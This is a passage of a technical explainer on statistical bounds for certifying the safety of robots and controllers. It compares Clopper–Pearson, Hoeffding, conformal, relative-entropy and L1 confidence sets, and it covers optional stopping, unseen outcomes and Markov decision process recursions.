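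The second loosening replaces I(q, p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger. Solving for p gives Hoeffding's bound. The replacement is accurate when p and q are both near one half but very poor when both are near zero. At q = 0 and p = 0.3%, I(q, p) is 0.0030 and the quadratic is 0.000018, about 167 times smaller.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound than the exact calculation for rare events because it doesn't account for their low variance. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.003 at p = 0.3%, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for the larger value whatever p is. The relative gap grows with the sample size, because on clean records the exact bound shrinks as 1/n and Hoeffding's as 1/√n. Certifying 0.3% takes 998 clean trials with the exact bound and about 166,000 with Hoeffding's. For common events, the choice hardly matters. In Langford's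 example, a weather classifier makes 38 errors in 100 forecasts, and the two-sided 90% interval runs from 26% to 50% by Hoeffding's formula and from 30% to 47% by exact calculation.

### A record with three unsafe trials

Suppose 3 of 1,000 trials were unsafe. A system with a risk of 0.5% would have three or fewer unsafe trials 26% of the time, so the test does not reject that risk. At a risk of 1%, the probability falls to 1.0%, and the test rejects that risk. The boundary is at 0.77%, where the probabilities of zero, one, two and three unsafe trials are 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.29% and 3.34%, which add up to 5%.

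No one has to search for the bound by hand, because it equals a quantile of a beta distribution. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this form. Beta distributions are defined on the interval from 0 to 1, and most statistical software includes them. The one-sided upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), here Beta(4, 997). The paper's interval is two-sided and assigns half of δ to the lower limit, which would raise the upper limit in this example to 0.87%. An evaluator who copies a "95% interval" from a software package usually gets this higher figure.

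| Method, for n = 1,000 and δ = 5% | k = 0 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 0.77% |
| Relative entropy | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 4.17% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.58% |

The last row uses the textbook method, which adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the observed rate. It gives the lowest bounds, but they don't have the stated confidence. A system with a risk of 0.1% has a 37% chance of showing no failures in the test. The method then gives a bound of 0, which is below the true risk, so its error rate for that system is 37% instead of 5%. Langford calls such intervals "fundamentally misleading" and recommends that researchers stop using them to report test results. GS and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson for their controllers because approximate intervals fall well short of their stated confidence when the risk is near 0 or 1.

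### A gate as the simplest learned system

In all these calculations the system was fixed before the trials. A learning procedure makes the system depend on them, and the simplest one has a single decision to learn. Suppose a developer runs n training trials of a shortcut through a warehouse, and a gate permits a robot to take the shortcut afterwards only if none of the trials was unsafe. The gate opens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The first use is a fresh trial, unsafe with probability p. The probability that the gate opens and the first use then fails is therefore

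p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the average risk of the previous section's obstacle controller, and it peaks at 0.37% for n = 100. The risk stays low because a shortcut either rarely fails or rarely gets through the gate. In general, the peak is at p = 1/(n + 1), where the derivative (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − (n + 1)p) is zero. For large n, the peak risk is about 0.37/n, which is about an eighth of the rule of three's bound, 3/n.

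Earlier data can lower this bound. If 1,000 separate trials beforehand had no failures, p is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. The formula increases with p over this interval, so its maximum is 0.22%, at p = 0.3%. The interval has a 5% chance of missing the true p, but even then the failure probability cannot exceed 0.37%.

Software engineers found the continuous-time version long ago. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield consider a fault that causes failures at an unknown rate r and is removed after the first failure. The fault remains after t hours of use with probability e^(−rt), so its average contribution to the failure rate at that time is r·e^(−rt), which is at most 1/(et) for any r. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). In an experiment with 31 known faults and a stable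 distribution of inputs, most observed times to failure were longer than the minimum implied by the bound. However, calculating the bound requires a value for N, and the result assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged.

A more lenient gate opens if at most two of the n training trials were unsafe. The failure probability is then p·F(2; p). For n = 100, it peaks at 1.37% when p is about 2.3%, nearly four times the peak for the strict gate. With p limited to 0.3%, the failure probability is 0.30%, practically equal to p, because the gate opens in 99.6% of cases and so filters out almost nothing.

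Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults that must cause d failures before anyone corrects them, and their simple model multiplies the bound by d. For d = 3 that gives 1.10/t. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the exact calculation gives 1.37/t, so their bound is about a fifth too low and is not conservative in this case.

Both gates depend on the data only through k, so the general sum for a procedure's average risk has n + 1 terms, one for each possible count. With n = 100 that is 101 terms, compared with 176,851 possible sets of counts if there were four kinds of outcome. The maximisation is also easy to do safely because there is only one variable, p. For these gates the slope of the failure probability is never steeper than n, so with n = 100 a grid of values of p spaced one millionth apart misses the true maximum by at most 0.005 percentage points. Adding that margin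 to the largest value found on the grid gives a guaranteed bound.

### A gate that has already opened

The 0.37% is an average over all data sets, including those that keep the gate shut, where nothing can go wrong. Once the gate is open, the probability that the next use fails is p. For a shortcut with a risk of 10%, the strict gate opens about once in 38,000 attempts, so the average risk is negligible. But when the gate does open, a robot that takes the shortcut still fails, on average, one use in ten. For an open gate, the relevant limit is still the 2.95% for 100 clean trials.

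Some methods have a guarantee that holds for most data sets, rather than only on average across data sets. Bian and Barber (2022) identify split conformal prediction as one such method in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*. It uses held-out data to build a set of possible outcomes for the next case. Duchi (2025) gives new arguments for this guarantee in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*.

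But even a guarantee that covers most data sets can hold only because the method makes an empty prediction on some of them. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found published safety checks of control systems that misread such a guarantee. Applied to yes-or-no data, the conformal method predicts "safe" after a sufficiently clean record and "safe or unsafe" after any other. The second prediction is never wrong. When the true risk is above the tolerated level, the method meets its guarantee only by making this empty prediction often enough, so a prediction of "safe" does not estimate the risk. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial intervals instead. They are right about how people read the theorem, but one can still get a valid bound from it by reporting the tolerated level after a sufficiently clean record and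 1 after any other. The Clopper–Pearson bound is never higher than this conformal bound, so there is no reason to use the conformal one.

The same thing has happened in an experiment. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests a procedure that certifies selections of recorded data for training controllers. On one task, a simulated walking robot called Ant, the procedure certified about 1% of the random draws of data, eight in all, and all eight violated the safety requirement. A naive estimate had put the share of violations at 5%. The result is still well within the guarantee, which allows false certificates on up to δ = 10% of draws. If a procedure certifies a share r of all data sets, the guarantee limits the false share of its certificates only to δ/r. Here r is about 1%, so the limit is above 1 and every certificate can be false. Eight certificates are a small sample, but the guarantee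 would allow the same result in a larger one.

### Several candidates

When a developer tests 20 candidates and chooses among them afterwards, the union bound gives each a share of δ/20. For a clean record of 100 trials, the bound rises from 2.95% to 5.8%. It nearly doubles because 20 is 1/δ, which makes ln(20/δ) twice ln(1/δ). Each further factor of 20 adds about another 3/n, so 400 candidates roughly triple the single-candidate bound and 8,000 roughly quadruple it. The union bound doesn't require the candidates' results to be independent, so the developer may test them all on the same situations.

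Skipping the correction weakens the guarantee. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies rules for when software may alter industrial images, shows by how much for its own method. The probability of false certification is at most 10% for one rule fixed in advance, but this bound would rise to 50% if a user could pick any passing rule from a menu of five. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the need for a correction with a simulated robot hand that manipulates an egg of uncertain mass and friction. They cite earlier work that chose the least risky of several controllers without correcting for the choice.

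The shares of δ need not be equal. Before the trials, a developer can give half of δ to a favourite and split the rest equally among the other 19. After 100 clean trials, the bound is then 3.6% for the favourite and 6.4% for each of the others. Langford calls the general version the Occam's razor bound.

A fresh sample often gives a better bound than any division of δ among the candidates. Testing twenty candidates with 100 trials each uses 2,000 trials and gives a bound of 5.8% at best. The developer could instead spend 50 trials on each candidate, choose one by any method, and run the remaining 1,000 trials on it. If none of these trials fails, the bound is 0.30%. The bound doesn't depend on the first 1,000 trials, so a poor choice of candidate may lead to a failed certificate but doesn't affect the bound's validity.

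### Stopping when the results look good

Clopper–Pearson assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance. If the tolerated risk is 3%, a system passes with no unsafe events in 99 trials, one in 157, or two in 208. An evaluator who starts with 99 trials and extends to 157 and then 208 if the system has not yet passed gives it three chances to pass. For a system whose risk is barely above 3%, the probability of a false pass is then 9.3%, although each test alone has an error rate below 5%. If the evaluator keeps adding trials and recomputing the bound indefinitely, the bound will at some point fall below the true risk with probability 1.

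Early stopping is a problem only if the evaluator continues testing after an unsafe trial. If she decides beforehand to give up at the first unsafe trial, she can stop at any time before then and report the bound 1 − δ^(1/n), where n is the number of safe trials so far. This bound can be false only if every trial is safe up to the first n at which the bound falls below p, and the probability of that is less than δ.

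They need a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all true at once with probability 1 − δ. Ray and Thakkar point out that Hoeffding's bound is valid only at a fixed sample size, and their tool uses such a sequence so that it can stop as soon as its interval is narrow enough. For yes-or-no data one simple construction goes as follows. After every trial, compute the probability of the record so far, averaged over all risks from 0 to 1, and divide it by its probability under a candidate p. The ratio is

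1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ).

If p is the true risk, the expected value of the ratio after the next trial equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that has this property and starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The evaluator therefore keeps every value of p whose ratio is below 1/δ, and may stop testing at any time.

This freedom makes the bounds looser. After 1,000 trials, the sequence gives a bound of 0.99% with no unsafe trials and 1.64% with three, compared with 0.30% and 0.77% at a fixed sample size. An evaluator who wants to check the results only three times can get a tighter bound by scheduling the checks in advance and giving each a third of δ. After 100 trials with none unsafe, this gives 4.0%, compared with 7.3% from the sequence.

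### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

Three unsafe trials in 1,000 give a bound of 0.77% whether the robot scratched three boxes or injured three people. A trial in which the robot missed someone by a centimetre also counts the same as one in an empty aisle. Because the count omits causes, it doesn't distinguish three collisions caused by one faulty sensor from three unrelated ones, even though repairing the sensor might prevent all collisions of the first kind.

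*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows how yes-or-no feedback makes it harder for a system to learn which actions are safe. Its example is a cleaning robot that must not roll off the stairs or vacuum up its owner's belongings. People find it more natural to label an action safe or unsafe than to give it a number. If a single unknown boundary separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, a robot that has only labels knows just that the boundary lies somewhere between the last state marked safe and the first marked unsafe. With numerical safety scores, it can fit a line and estimate where the line crosses zero, which leaves a much smaller region of doubt even when the scores are noisy.

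Bennett and colleagues make up for the missing information by choosing which states to have labelled. Their algorithm sends the robot towards states whose safety is in doubt, using only actions already known to be safe, and requests labels for those states between episodes. They prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training. The proof requires a correctly specified family of possible safety boundaries, error-free labels and one policy known from the start to be safe, such as not moving.

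The numbers help in their example because the score is assumed to be linear in the state. Without such an assumption, graded scores can't tighten the bound when no trial shows any harm. Suppose each trial receives a harm score between 0 and 1, the evaluator wants to bound the average harm, and all 1,000 scores are 0. The evaluator can't exclude systems whose harm is always exactly 0 or 1, so no valid bound can be below the 0.30% of the yes-or-no case. Most methods for graded scores give looser bounds. Hoeffding's and Anderson's bounds are both 3.9%, and the formula of Maurer and Pontil, which Phan and colleagues describe as a refinement that uses the observed variance, gives 0.86%.

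Graded scores are better when unsafe events are common and mostly mild. If 100 of the 1,000 trials had a harm score of 0.1 and the rest 0, the count alone limits the share of harmful trials to 11.7%. The count doesn't record how mild the events were, so its limit on the average harm is also 11.7%. Maurer and Pontil's formula, applied to the scores, lowers that limit to 2.1%. However, the average harm is a different quantity from the risk, and it can be low even when a rare disaster is possible.

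Vincent and colleagues use a method that keeps some information about severity without averaging costs. The evaluator records a cost for each trial, such as the force of the hardest contact, and takes the highest of the n costs as the threshold. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new trial's cost exceeds this threshold is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). This is the same formula as for a record with no failures, even though the threshold is chosen from the data. After 1,000 trials, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.30% of future trials will be worse than the worst one on record. If the hardest contact was gentle, this is much more informative than a count of zero injuries.

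## Proofs for several outcomes and for runs of many steps

A count of unsafe trials gives a tight bound, but only for the system that produced the count. To reuse a record for other systems, an evaluator has to note which of several outcomes each trial had, as in the warehouse log of clear aisles, people and spills. There are m possible outcomes, and outcome i has an unknown probability P(i) and occurs in a fraction P̂(i) of the n trials. The evaluator needs a confidence set for all m probabilities at once, and the worst case over such a set can be many times higher than the bound from a count.

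### A ball around the observed frequencies

The simplest set contains every distribution Q whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies, Σ|P̂(i) − Q(i)|, is at most some radius r. In 2003, Weissman and colleagues published an inequality that gives a valid radius:

Pr(Σ|P̂(i) − P(i)| ≥ r) ≤ (2ᵐ − 2) · e^(−nr²/2).

It follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest excess, over all groups of outcomes, of a group's observed share over its true probability. There are 2ᵐ groups, but the empty group and the group of all outcomes never have an excess. For each of the others, a trial gives a yes-or-no observation (did its outcome belong to the group?), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an excess of r/2 to e^(−nr²/2). Adding up these probabilities for the 2ᵐ − 2 groups gives the inequality. Setting its right-hand side equal to δ yields

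r = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ)).

For m = 4, n = 500 and δ = 0.05, there are 14 groups and the radius is 0.150.

If each outcome has a harm score, the worst case is the distribution in the ball with the highest average harm, and finding it doesn't require a general-purpose solver. Moving probability from one outcome to another adds twice the amount moved to the L1 distance, because one outcome loses that amount and the other gains it, so the ball allows a total move of r/2. Each unit moved raises the average by the difference in harm between the two outcomes. The worst case therefore moves r/2 from the least harmful outcome to the most harmful one. If the least harmful outcome has less than r/2, the rest comes from the next least harmful. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, note that the computation takes little more time than reading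 through the outcomes once.

Suppose a robot makes 500 deliveries: 400 without incident, 70 in which it stops for help, 30 in which it scrapes a shelf, and none in which it injures anyone. If only an injury counts as unsafe, the worst case moves 0.075 of the probability from incident-free deliveries to injuries, so the bound is 7.5%. Recording only whether each delivery caused an injury gives a bound of 0.6%. But the ball also gives a bound for any other way of scoring the outcomes. With harm scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the observed average is 0.032 and the worst case is 0.107.

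Schuurmans, Sopasakis and Patrinos (2019), in *Safe Learning-Based Control of Stochastic Jump Linear Systems*, use L1 balls to design controllers for systems whose dynamics switch at random among finitely many modes. They derive one radius from an inequality about cumulative frequencies and another from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent observations is likely to stray from its average. For the robot's record, these radii are 0.486 and 0.271, both much larger than 0.150. The McDiarmid radius is the smallest only with many outcomes and very large samples. With 1,000 outcomes and 100 million observations, it is 0.0035, while the inequality of Weissman and colleagues gives 0.0037.

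### Why the bound is twelve times higher

The ball's bound is higher than the yes-or-no bound because it covers 14 groups of outcomes instead of one and uses Hoeffding's inequality for each group instead of the exact binomial calculation. Changing one of these at a time separates their effects.

| Bound on the risk of injury, n = 500, δ = 5% | Exact binomial | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Covering injury only | 0.60% | 5.5% |
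| Covering all 14 groups | 1.1% | 7.5% |

Covering every group multiplies the bound by less than two, while switching to Hoeffding's inequality multiplies it by about seven to nine. So most of the gap comes from the shape of the ball, which allows the same absolute error for an outcome that never occurred as for one that occurred in half the trials.

An evaluator can use the set used for the table's lower-left entry. It contains every distribution that gives each of the 14 groups a probability no higher than the group's Clopper–Pearson limit, computed at confidence 1 − δ/14. By the union bound, the set contains P with probability at least 1 − δ. Its constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the highest average harm over the set. But the number of groups roughly doubles with each new outcome. With 20 outcomes there are about a million groups, and the bound for a group never seen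 in 500 trials rises to 3.3%. Limiting only individual outcomes requires far fewer constraints, but it can loosen the bound. With four outcomes, each unseen outcome has a limit of 0.87%, and a controller that fails on two unseen outcomes gets a bound of 1.7% instead of 1.1%.

### Relative-entropy and chi-squared sets

The relative-entropy sets of Van Parys and colleagues, I(P̂, Q) ≤ κ, adapt their width to the frequencies. The counting argument behind the earlier finite-sample inequality gives a valid radius of

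κ = ((m − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n,

with m − 1 instead of m because the last frequency follows from the others. In the robot example κ is 0.043, and the bound for an unseen outcome is 1 − e^(−κ), or 4.2%. Agrawal, in *Finite-sample concentration of the multinomial in relative entropy* (2020), proved a sharper inequality. It reduces the radius to 0.019 and the bound to 1.9%.

A chi-squared set instead limits the sum Σ(P̂(i) − Q(i))²/Q(i). When Q is the true distribution, this sum has an average of (m − 1)/n if all m outcomes are possible, and less otherwise. Markov's inequality therefore makes (m − 1)/(nδ) a valid radius, which is 0.12 here and gives a bound of 10.7% for an unseen outcome. A better proof could lower this bound only slightly. If three of the four outcomes each have a probability of about 1 in 29,000, at least one of them turns up in 500 trials slightly more than 5% of the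 time, and a single appearance raises the sum to about 0.113. A fixed radius must therefore be at least that large, which puts the bound above 10%. The sum grows this much because it divides by a tiny probability. Relative entropy takes a logarithm instead, so the same appearance raises it only to about 0.006.

| Set, for m = 4, n = 500, δ = 5% | Outcome never seen | Outcome seen in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
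| Exact limits for all 14 groups | 1.1% | 56.1% |
| Relative entropy, Agrawal's radius | 1.9% | 59.6% |
| Relative entropy, counting radius | 4.2% | 64.4% |
| L1 ball | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Chi-squared | 10.7% | 66.4% |

The L1 ball is second best for common outcomes and second worst for unseen ones, so it is better suited to bounding average performance than rare failures. Large-sample formulas would lower the relative-entropy bound for an unseen outcome to 0.78% and the chi-squared bound to 1.5%, but they come with no guarantee for rare outcomes. Dividing by P̂(i) instead of Q(i) in the chi-squared sum gives a bound of 0 after any clean record, as does reversing the arguments of relative entropy.

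### Outcomes that nobody has seen

All of these sets require a complete list of outcomes. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, illustrates the difficulty with a report from New Zealand's health ministry on 75 types of cancer. The 58 new cases among Māori women and girls under 30 in 2006 covered only 37 types, but the other 38 are still possible. With a known list of k outcomes, an evaluator can apply the rule of three to each and correct for the number of outcomes, which limits the probability of every unseen outcome to ln(k/δ)/n. For the 75 types this is 12.6%. The limit rises with k, and it is useless if nobody knows how long the list is (Painsky points out that there are far more than 75 types of cancer).

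Painsky's main result is a limit that does not depend on the length of the list. A short argument gives the same limit. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/q outcomes can have a probability of q or more. Each of these is missing from n trials with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that at least one is missing is therefore at most (1 − q)ⁿ/q, and the limit is the q that solves

(1 − q)ⁿ/q = δ.

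Painsky derives the limit differently, by minimising over an exponent, but the same equation holds at the minimum. The limit is 8.9% for the cancer data. For 1,000 trials it is 0.78%, compared with 0.30% for a single outcome named in advance, and it is lower than the corrected rule of three once the list has more than about 125 outcomes. This limit can barely be improved, because if 129 outcomes are equally likely, 1,000 trials miss at least one of them more than 5% of the time, so no limit that depends only on n and δ can be below 1/129, or 0.775%. When the list is short and known, Painsky also gives a numerical method that uses its length to lower the limit.

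These limits apply to each unseen outcome separately, but a safety evaluator usually needs to bound their total probability. In the earlier log of 1,000 situations from a million equally likely ones, each unseen situation has a probability of one in a million, but together they have a probability of 99.9%. To bound the total, an evaluator can split the record, list the outcomes seen in the first 500 trials, and count each of the next 500 as a 1 if its outcome is not on the list. Clopper–Pearson applies because these counts form a yes-or-no record. If no new outcome appears, the total probability of all outcomes off the list is at most 0.6%, and if three trials produce new outcomes, the limit is 1.5%. The evaluator can then count every outcome off the list as unsafe.

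### When a bound has to use the data

Painsky's limit depends on n and δ but not on what the trials showed. This is possible because each trial has exactly one outcome. Many safety logs are checklists that can record several hazards per trial, such as rain, glare and a pedestrian on a single drive. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) covers such records. It assumes that hazards occur independently of one another and that each has the same probability in every trial, though these probabilities need not add up to 1.

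With a known number of hazards, the corrected rule of three still works, and Colombi and colleagues tighten it slightly. With an unlimited number, they prove that no useful limit can depend on n and δ alone, even if the average number of hazards per trial is finite, because any number of hazards can share the same probability. A hazard that occurs in 5% of trials has a 0.6% chance of never occurring in 100 trials. With ten such hazards, the chance of missing at least one is 5.8%, which is too high for a limit of 5% to hold with 95% confidence. With 1,000, the chance is 99.7%. Any proposed limit below 1 fails in the same way if there are enough hazards with probabilities just above it.

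The data can limit how many hazards are common, because thousands of common hazards would produce many hazards per trial. Colombi and colleagues first compute an upper limit S on the average number of hazards per trial. At most S/q hazards can then have a probability of q or more, so the previous argument works with S/q in place of 1/q. After 1,000 trials with an average of three hazards each, their method limits the probability of every unseen hazard to about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. They also prove that no valid method can give a much tighter limit in the worst case.

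They propose using the limit as a stopping rule, collecting trials until it falls below a chosen threshold, and they say the guarantee then holds by construction. But the limit is valid only at a fixed n, so the guarantee does not follow, for the same reason that repeated Clopper–Pearson bounds failed. The rule controlled the error as intended in their simulations, probably because the limit depends on the data only through an average that changes little in large samples.

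Confidence sets for a whole distribution face the same obstacle. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer study total variation distance when there may be infinitely many outcomes. No radius fixed in advance works for every distribution, so they derive one from the sample and show that it is, in a precise sense, the best possible.

### One confidence set for each state and action

In a run of many steps, each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. A finite Markov decision process models such a run with finite sets of states and actions. When the controller takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of what happened earlier. Some states are unsafe, and the risk is the probability of reaching one of them within H steps.

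The evaluator builds a confidence set C(s, a) for the next-state probabilities of every pair of state and action. With N pairs, each set gets confidence 1 − δ/N, so all of them contain the true probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Let V(s, h) be the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state by step H, starting from state s at step h. V(s, h) is 1 if s is unsafe, and V(s, H) is 0 for every other state. Working backwards from step H, the evaluator computes

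V(s, h) = max Σ Q(s′) · V(s′, h + 1), where a is the controller's action in s and the maximum is over all Q in C(s, a).

If every set contains the true probabilities, V(s, h) is at least the true risk. The proof is by induction backwards from step H, where the two are equal. If the claim holds at step h + 1, the true risk at step h is at most the average of V(s′, h + 1) under the true probabilities. V(s, h) is the maximum of this average over the candidates, which include the true probabilities, so it is at least the true risk. Each maximisation has the same form as the robot's harm calculation, with V(s′, h + 1) as the harm score, so for L1 balls the evaluator moves probability from the safest next state to the most dangerous one.

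In an interval Markov decision process, the sets of plausible distributions are defined by a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. In the worst case, every next state receives at least its lower limit. The remaining probability goes to the most dangerous states first, filling each up to its upper limit until none is left.

Since the confidence sets concern only the environment, a developer may again choose a controller after seeing the data. Taking the maximum over actions as well gives a bound for every controller at once. The certificates for tool-using agents from the opening section rely on this kind of recursion. When the data come from logged runs, the number of visits to a state is random and may depend on what happened during earlier visits, so a set designed for a fixed sample size can lose its confidence level. Using a confidence sequence for each state-action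 pair fixes this problem.

### Fifty identical steps

Does modelling the steps give a better bound than counting unsafe runs? Suppose a robot completes 1,000 runs of 50 steps without an unsafe event, and every step is an independent trial with the same risk q. Pooling the steps gives 50,000 clean trials, so

q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/50,000).

A run is safe if all 50 steps are safe, so its risk is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. Inserting the limit on q gives

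1 − (δ^(1/50,000))⁵⁰ = 1 − δ^(1/1,000),

which is exactly the bound for 1,000 clean runs, 0.30% at 95% confidence. The 50,000 steps look like much more evidence than 1,000 runs, but the bound has to cover 50 steps as well, and the two factors cancel.

If the evaluator doesn't know that the steps are identical and gives each of the 50 its own confidence set, each set has 1,000 observations and an error probability of δ/50. The limit for each step is then 0.69%. The recursion combines these limits into a bound of 29%, nearly a hundred times the whole-run bound from the same data.

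The recursion assumes that every step has the highest risk its own set allows. But if all 50 steps were that risky at the same time, 1,000 clean runs would be almost impossible. A joint set that tests all the step risks together can rule out such combinations. The probability of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − run risk)^1,000 however the risk is divided among the steps, and rejecting every combination that makes this probability less than δ brings the bound back to 0.30%. The recursion can't use a joint set because it requires rectangularity, meaning that the choice of worst-case probabilities for one pair doesn't restrict the choice for another. Rectangularity makes the problem easy to solve one state at a time, but it loosens the bound by combining the worst cases from every state.

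### When stepwise modelling helps

Stepwise modelling helps when the evaluator can collect more data about the dangerous states than complete runs would supply. Suppose a robot is either in an open aisle or near a person, and can collide only when near a person. If it doesn't collide, it returns to the open aisle at the next step. Engineers record 10,000 single steps from the open aisle, of which 100 bring it near a person, and 100 single steps near a person, none with a collision. With half of δ for each state, the probability of moving near a person is at most 1.2%, and the probability of then colliding is at most 3.6%. The recursion gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the risk for a run of 50 steps. The same 10,100 steps would make 202 complete runs, and if none had a collision, the whole-run bound would be 1.5%, which is tighter than the stepwise bound with these data.

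The engineers then place the robot near a person another 4,900 times, again without a collision. With 5,000 steps now observed in that state, the limit on the collision probability falls to 0.074%, and the bound for a run falls to 0.043%. Getting the same bound from complete runs would take about 6,900 runs without a collision, or 345,000 steps, because ordinary runs spend nearly all their time in the open aisle. This comparison is fair only if the model is right. If the collision risk depends on how fast the robot approached, and the engineers always placed it there at rest, their tests don't justify the 0.043% bound.

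For similar reasons, the stepwise method can use interrupted runs and logs from an old controller. A run that ends after 30 steps for an unrelated reason contributes 30 transitions. An old controller's log is informative about a new controller wherever both take the same action in the same state. If the log has no example of an action that the new controller takes in some state, the confidence set for that state and action includes every distribution, and the bound is vacuous unless such states are hard to reach.

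The main drawback is that there are many pairs and each needs its own observations. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this number for systems made of separate parts. In one of their examples, an administrator maintains a network of machines, and each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. With ten machines in a ring, the full model has 1,024 states and needs 1,024 distributions over next states for each action. The factored model needs only 80 failure probabilities, one for each machine under each of the eight possible combinations of its own condition and its two neighbours' conditions. In their experiments, using this structure reduced the number of samples by orders of magnitude. The factored model assumes that machines fail independently once the current state is known, which would be false if they shared a power supply.

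Factoring also makes the worst case harder to compute, because the set of products of two distributions is usually not convex. Suppose one part fails with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives an interval for each of the four joint outcomes, but the intervals allow combinations that no p and q can produce. For instance, they allow a probability of 0.18 that both parts fail and 0.14 that only the first fails. A probability of 0.18 that both fail requires p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and the probability that only the first fails is then 0.42. Schnitzer and colleagues add linear constraints that exclude many of these impossible combinations. The resulting set still contains every possible product, so the bound remains valid.

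Using more structure does not always reduce the number of samples needed. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues, 2025) studies deterministic machines and tries to learn which input sequences are safe. Its example is a coffee machine with four inputs, for which 272 of the 1,024 sequences of five inputs are safe. The number of samples the theorem requires grows with the number of safe sequences, so 1,000 samples give a confidence of only 45%, and 95% would take about 11,000. Since the machine is deterministic, testing each of the 1,024 sequences once would show exactly which are safe, and 1,000 random sequences with a binomial interval would estimate the share of unsafe ones to within about three percentage points.

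### Systems that vary from run to run

The recursion also works for a system whose transition probabilities differ slightly between runs, for example because of wear or changing conditions. *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) assumes that the distributions behind any two recorded transitions from the same state and time differ by at most w in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations but not identical distributions, so the observed frequencies are still close to the average of the distributions that produced them. If a new run's distribution is within w of each recorded one, it is also within w of their average. The ball around the observed frequencies therefore needs a radius of w plus a margin for sampling error.

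The example has ten ordinary states, two unsafe states and eight goal states, and a run lasts at most ten steps. At each step before the last, the system enters an unsafe state with probability 30% and a goal state with probability 30%. The last step splits the remaining runs evenly between unsafe and goal states, so the risk is exactly 50%. Allowing w = 0.2 raises the worst-case risk to 83%, because the adversary can move a probability of 0.2 from the goal states to the unsafe states at every step. Adding the sampling margin for 100,000 transitions raises it to 93%.

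Most of that last increase is avoidable. Mazumdar and colleagues bound the error of each of the 20 probabilities separately and add the results, which gives a margin of 0.058. The inequality of Weissman and colleagues gives 0.009. The published proof also has a gap, because it applies the union bound only to the next states of one state at one time. The recursion needs the sets for all ten ordinary states and all ten steps to hold at once, so δ has to be divided by 100. With this correction, the inequality of Weissman and colleagues gives a margin of 0.010 and a bound of 85%. The published figure of 93% is still valid because its margin is larger than necessary. More data could not bring the bound below 83%, because that part comes from the assumed variation.

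### Bellman distributional certificates

Some systems become unsafe only through accumulation, as when a power line carries slightly too much current for too long. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, bound the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget, with later costs discounted by a factor of γ per step. The state alone does not determine how close a run is to exceeding its budget, so they add the remaining budget to the state and call a run unsafe once that budget falls below zero. To keep the list of budgets finite, they round the initial budget down and every cost up, and set aside a small allowance for costs after a final step. These adjustments raise the computed probability, so the bound stays valid. "Bellman" in the title refers to the Bellman equation, the standard backward recursion for decisions over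 time.

Tracking the remaining budget multiplies the number of states without adding confidence sets, because the next state depends on the current state and action, not on the budget. One set for each original state-action pair therefore works for every budget, step and policy. Checking each policy separately would require a union bound over all the policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

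Each set consists of the distributions Q with I(P̂, Q) ≤ κ, where κ is the counting radius with δ divided among the pairs. Lu and Yi put P̂ first so that next states missing from the sample remain possible. If the arguments were reversed, ten samples per pair with no transition to an unsafe state would give a certificate of exactly 0 for runs of any length.

Relative entropy also limits how quickly the bound loosens over a long run. The relative entropy between the distributions of two entire runs is the sum of the average relative entropies of their steps, so it is at most Hκ after H steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most √(Hκ/2) between the two distributions. The margin for sampling error therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas margins from separate L1 balls can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose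 there are 20 pairs with four possible next states each, 5,000 samples per pair contain no transition to an unsafe state, and the evaluator cannot rule out such a transition from any state. For a run of 50 steps, the relative-entropy sets give a bound of 27% and L1 balls give 77%. The method needs a lot of data, since even the 27% bound takes 100,000 samples with no unsafe transition.

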